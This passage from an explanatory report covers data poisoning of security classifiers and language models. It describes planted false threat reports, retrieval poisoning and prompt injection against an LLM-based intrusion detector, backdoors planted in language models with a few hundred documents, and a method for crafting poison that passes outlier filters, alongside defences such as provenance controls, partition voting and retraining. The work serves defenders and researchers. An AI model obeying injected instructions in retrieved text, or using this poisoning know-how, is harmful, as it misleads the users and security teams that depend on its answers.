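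This study predates the current generation of models and does not show how many false reports would mislead a current model. The newer experiments make the idea more credible. False claims about companies shifted models' preferences, and fluent false claims survived automatic rewriting much better than gibberish did. A fake report also needs no trigger, since any question about the malware it describes could produce the false answer. But genuine reports on the same malware would contradict the fake one, so an attacker would probably do best with a new or obscure threat.

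### Documents that a model only looks up

Many security assistants also use information from outside their training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker who plants a false document in the database can change the model's answers without changing the model. This is closer to evasion than to data poisoning, although one planted document can affect the answers to many users' queries.

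*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies two such attacks on an intrusion detector. The detector describes each network flow in words, retrieves similar past flows and their labels from a database, and asks a language model to classify the new one. In the first attack, the database contains records of real attacks labeled "benign". These records closely resemble the attacker's new traffic, so the search ranks them highly. In the second, called prompt injection, a retrieved document contains an instruction that tells the model how to answer.

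Their main defence compares each record with the typical record of every class and lowers its rank if its label does not fit. Relative to the undefended system's performance on clean data, the defended system scored 1.0 when 1% of the database was poisoned and 0.57 when 30% was. Retrieving several documents instead of one also reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 35–55% to 0.6–2.4%.

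But full recovery only restores the system's original performance, which was weak. On the same 499 clean flows, the undefended system had an average F1 score of 0.27, compared with 0.68 for XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees. Apurba and colleagues therefore recommend using their system alongside conventional detectors, mainly because it can explain its decisions.

A single web page can poison both the data a model retrieves and the data it is trained on. An assistant might retrieve a fake threat report today, and a crawler might add the same report to the training text of next year's model. Deleting the report from the retrieval database immediately stops it from influencing new answers, but deleting it from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it.

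## Defences for the training pipeline

A defender can act when records arrive, before or during training, before deployment, or after discovering an attack. Rejecting a bad record early is usually easier than removing its effect from a trained model. But each defence relies on some assumption about the poisoned data, and an attacker who knows the defence can often violate that assumption.

### Controlling who contributes

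The most detailed official advice is NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the three US agencies wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) The announcement of 22 May, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guide lists ten practices, of which four bear most directly on poisoning:

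- Use authoritative sources where possible, and log the origin of the data and every later change in a signed database that nobody can edit unnoticed.
- Compute cryptographic hashes of the data to detect changes in storage or transit.
- Have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version digitally.
- Classify the data and restrict access to it.

Organisations that use other people's data should also check it for malicious material before storing it and sign it on arrival. The guide advises them to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data is free from known compromised material.

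These controls work well against later tampering, but only if the data was sound when the organisation received it. Hashes, for instance, reveal the image replacements that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. An attack email for SpamBayes, however, arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, so its hash will always match. Security tools also cannot be trained only on data from authoritative sources, because they need examples of real attacks, which come from attackers.

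The guide suggests federated learning to protect privacy, but this could make poisoning harder to find because the central server cannot inspect the training records.

An owner can also limit how many training records any one account or sender supplies. This helps only if attackers cannot easily pose as many contributors, and they often can. The uploads that misled Microsoft's antivirus system in 2013, for example, came through Tor.

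### Filters that remove outliers

Most filters assume that poison looks different from genuine data. RONI, the SpamBayes defence, tests how each email affects accuracy, but deleting outliers before training is simpler and more common. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes three attacks that could each get past five outlier filters.

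| Filter | Records it removes | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the mean of their class | The attacker computes poison that stays within the limit |
| Slab | Those far from their class mean, measured along the line between the two class means | The same |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model fits a cluster of poison better than a single record |
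| SVD | Those that do not fit the main patterns of variation in the data | A cluster of poison can become part of the main patterns |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poison records are each other's neighbours |

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool. If an attacker adds six identical records, each has five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group lies from everything else. Deleting duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can make small random changes to each copy.

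The L2 and slab filters depend on class means, which a small amount of poison barely moves. The attacker therefore treats their limits as fixed and searches for the most damaging records inside them. One of the three attacks does this by working backwards from the model the attacker wants:

1. The attacker adds mislabelled copies of test records to the clean data and trains a "decoy" model, which makes many mistakes.
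2. The attacker looks for poison that would make the defender's training end at the decoy. Training ends where the pulls of all the records on the model's weights cancel out, so at the decoy the poison must satisfy Σ ∇ℓ (clean records) + Σ ∇ℓ (poison records) = 0. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of a record's loss, and regularisation adds a further term.
3. The search allows only records that would pass the filters. The attacker repeats it with other decoys and keeps the most damaging result.

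On spam data, this attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while one that followed the gradient step by step took 286 minutes. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for an SVM and a filter whose fixed limits have a suitable shape, copies of two different records can do as much damage as a more varied set.

The spam experiment used 4,137 clean emails from the Enron collection. The attacker added poisoned emails equal to 3% of that number, or about 124. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more emails in total than the attacker had added, but the SVM's error still rose from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the same percentage of poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, whose designers had not considered filters, failed against these defences.

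The attacker in these tests had a large advantage because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacks also produced word counts instead of readable emails, so a person might have noticed them. An error of 24% affects mail in general, so an owner could discover it by testing the filter on a few hundred emails with reliable labels, but a targeted attack would be much harder to notice.

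### A bound on the worst attack

A filter that has survived every known attack may still fail against a better one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate limit on the damage that any attack could do after outlier removal.

The calculation uses the fact that training selects the model with the lowest total loss. Take any candidate model θ, and let ε be the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones. Whatever poison the attacker adds, the candidate's total loss, divided by the number of clean records, is at most

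U(θ) = average loss on clean records + ε × largest loss on any record that passes the filter.

Suppose the candidate has an average loss of 0.03 on clean records and a loss of at most 0.2 on any record that passes the filter, and ε is 30%. Then U is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.09. Training cannot end at a model with a total loss above 0.09, because the candidate's total would be lower. The trained model's average loss on the clean records is therefore at most 0.09. An SVM's loss is at least 1 on every record it misclassifies, so it misclassifies at most 9% of the clean records. An algorithm searches for the candidate with the smallest U, which gives the tightest limit, and produces a strong attack as a by-product.

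With a filter based on the true class means, the limit on the error was 7% for images of the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. Both limits assume ε = 30%, meaning that poisoned records make up 23% of all training records. The strongest attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found raised the error to only 4%. A classifier of film reviews was much more vulnerable, with 3% poison raising its error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker more ways to build damaging records that pass the filter.

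A real filter has to estimate the class means from data that includes the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image sets when ε was 5% or less. At 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated means enough to tilt the slab filter, which then accepted records far outside its original limits. The error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%.

The limit also assumes that future data resembles the clean training data and that the filter removes little important data. Calculating it requires a clean dataset, which the owner of a running system may not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for comparing defences during design. Like the Kearns and Li limit, it covers only average error, so it does not rule out a targeted attack.

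### Partition voting

A defender can limit how much influence each record has on training instead of removing records. ANTIDOTE, the network anomaly detector, does this by relying on medians. By contrast, Koh and colleagues found that penalising large weights more heavily can make a model easier to poison. A flexible model can sometimes fit the poison and still treat genuine records correctly, and a heavier penalty makes this harder.

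Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that gives a guarantee for each individual input:

1. A hash function assigns every training record to one of *k* partitions. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding one record never moves another.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each partition.
3. All the models vote on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

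A poison record enters only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a file, 170 for "benign" and 80 for "malicious". Each vote that switches from "benign" to "malicious" narrows the gap of 90 by two, so 45 switches produce a tie at 125 votes each. Ties go to the lower-numbered class. If "benign" is class 0 and "malicious" is class 1, no set of 45 poison records can change the verdict. If the numbering is reversed, the guarantee covers only 44 records.

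In general, the number of poison records that cannot change the verdict is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender uses the rival that gives the lowest result. The formula counts additions and deletions. Altering an existing record counts as both, so in the example the attacker could alter 22 records without changing the verdict.

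The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and road signs. The last column gives the number of added or deleted records at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and covered by the guarantee.

| Data and number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the images |
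|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits, 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, as the vote was wrong on over half |
| Road signs, 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |

For the digits, which are easy to learn from few examples, using more models slightly increased protection and slightly reduced accuracy. For the photographs, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both protection and accuracy. A malware detector that has to recognise many families would probably behave more like the photograph classifier, although Levine and Feizi did not test one.

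The method can never guarantee protection against more poison samples than half the number of models, so it only suits attacks that use few of them. StingRay's successful attacks on Drebin used 77 poison apps on average, so the defender would need at least 154 models, all in agreement. The main backdoor tests by Severi and colleagues used 6,000 poison files. Withstanding those would take at least 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 of the 600,000 files in EMBER. Withstanding the 250 documents that gave language models a backdoor would take at least 500 models, each trained on 1/500 of the text.

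According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by combining copies of smaller partitions into overlapping training sets. Larger improvements may be hard to find, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods, when used with the learner that needs the least data, come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is true.

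Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change labels but not records. Every model learns general features from all the records without their labels, and the method divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy, and their predictions for half of the images withstood 392 changed labels. This could help an organisation with trustworthy files and unreliable labels, but it would not protect a detector that learns from VirusTotal, where the attacker can upload the files as well.

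### Testing the finished model

Before deployment, the owner can test a retrained detector on records with trusted labels. This test catches indiscriminate attacks such as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, but it works only if the test set contains the kind of input the attacker targets. StingRay and most backdoors barely change the results on ordinary test files, and Jigsaw Puzzle also evaded methods that search for hidden triggers.

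The trusted labels also need a more reliable source than the training labels. If both come from the same antivirus engines, a file those engines misclassify may be in the test set with the wrong label, and the evaluation will count the poisoned detector as correct when it gives that same label.

### Watching for drift

Many owners of malware classifiers monitor them after deployment for drift, which occurs when new files no longer resemble the training data. A drift detector ranks files by how unusual they are, and an analyst examines the highest-ranked ones, which might include malware that fooled the classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested whether poisoning could defeat the classifier and the drift detector at once.

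In the simulation, the analyst usually examines the 500 most unusual files from one month's 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. The system also adds the most unusual files to the data on which it retrains both tools. The attacker can exploit this because a benign program with a strange trigger is likely to rank as unusual. The attacker knows 10% of the original training files, calculates a trigger on a substitute model and adds it to benign files, which keep their correct labels. The attack succeeds if malware with the trigger passes as benign and is not among the 500 files the analyst examines.

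Against the classifier alone, 100 poison files with the strongest trigger were enough for a 100% success rate on the Windows data. Against both tools, adding more poison sometimes lowered the success rate. This happened with the drift detectors CADE and Transcendent when they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it.

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to a lack of space in the autoencoder's compressed representation, where the autoencoder must keep different files apart to reconstruct them. Many poison files crowd the region around the average benign file, so retraining moves files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual.

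Their measurements only partly support this. On the Windows data, with a trigger calculated on a small autoencoder, the average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poison files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder as the drift detector, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. It also fell slightly in the small autoencoder when the attacker had calculated the trigger on an ordinary classifier. An attacker could therefore avoid the problem by using less poison or calculating the trigger on a different substitute model.

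It is also unclear how much of the attack's success came from poisoning. The strongest trigger, calculated on an ordinary classifier, got 100% of the Windows malware past a classifier trained on clean data, which is evasion rather than poisoning. With the weakest trigger, the success rate was 78% without poisoning and 86% after 1,000 poison files. On the Android data, the weakest trigger's success rate rose from 72% to 88% with 4,000 poison files. Partition voting would offer no guarantee against triggers that also work on clean models.

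The simulation favoured the attacker in one respect, because every file added at retraining was poison. On a real system, some of the added files would be genuine.

### Rollback, retraining and removal

When an owner discovers poison, the quickest response is to roll back to a model from before the attack. The owner has to know when the first poison record arrived, and the old model lacks everything the detector has since learned about new malware. After a gradual attack such as Boiling Frog, the last clean model may be several weeks old. The log of data origins that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend can help to date the attack and find other records from the same source.

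Retraining without the poison records keeps the newer data. It removes the effect completely if the owner finds every poison record, but otherwise the result depends on the attack. In the earlier threshold example, 20 poison records raised the threshold from 5 to 5.67. If the owner deletes 15 of them and retrains, the threshold falls to 5.19.

Removing only some of the poison has a less predictable effect on backdoors. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poison documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not, so removing 150 of the 250 might have stopped the attack. In malware tests by Severi and colleagues, however, a quarter of the 6,000 poison files still let 69% of the malware through, so removing the other three quarters would probably have left a working backdoor.

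A third option is to remove the influence of known poison from the trained model without retraining from scratch. This is simple and exact for some models. SpamBayes stores word counts, so the owner can subtract the words of a poison email and get the scores the filter would have had without it. With partition voting, the owner retrains only the models whose partitions contained poison, so 20 known poison records require retraining at most 20 of the 250 models.

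In a neural network, each record can affect many weights at once, so the owner cannot remove a record's influence by subtracting a count and has to rely on approximate methods. One such method, a pruning method that Spelter and colleagues published in 2026, nearly eliminated their password-guessing backdoor at most poison fractions, but at one fraction 26% of the attacks still succeeded.

Retraining from scratch on clean data should have removed the backdoor in every case, but it requires the original training data and a way to identify the poison in it, whereas pruning requires only the trigger and some trusted records. Further training on clean data without pruning may achieve very little, as Hu and colleagues found with the file-path backdoor in their largest model.

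The owner of a spam filter or malware classifier can usually roll back at once and retrain over the following days. Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far more, so its developer has a stronger reason to accept an approximate repair, even though part of the backdoor may survive.

### The legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under paragraph 5, the safeguards must suit the circumstances and the risks and include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The paragraph does not prescribe a method, so a provider could choose filtering, provenance checks or something else.

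The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

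Most spam filters and malware detectors will probably fall outside these rules. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk when it is a safety component, and recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.
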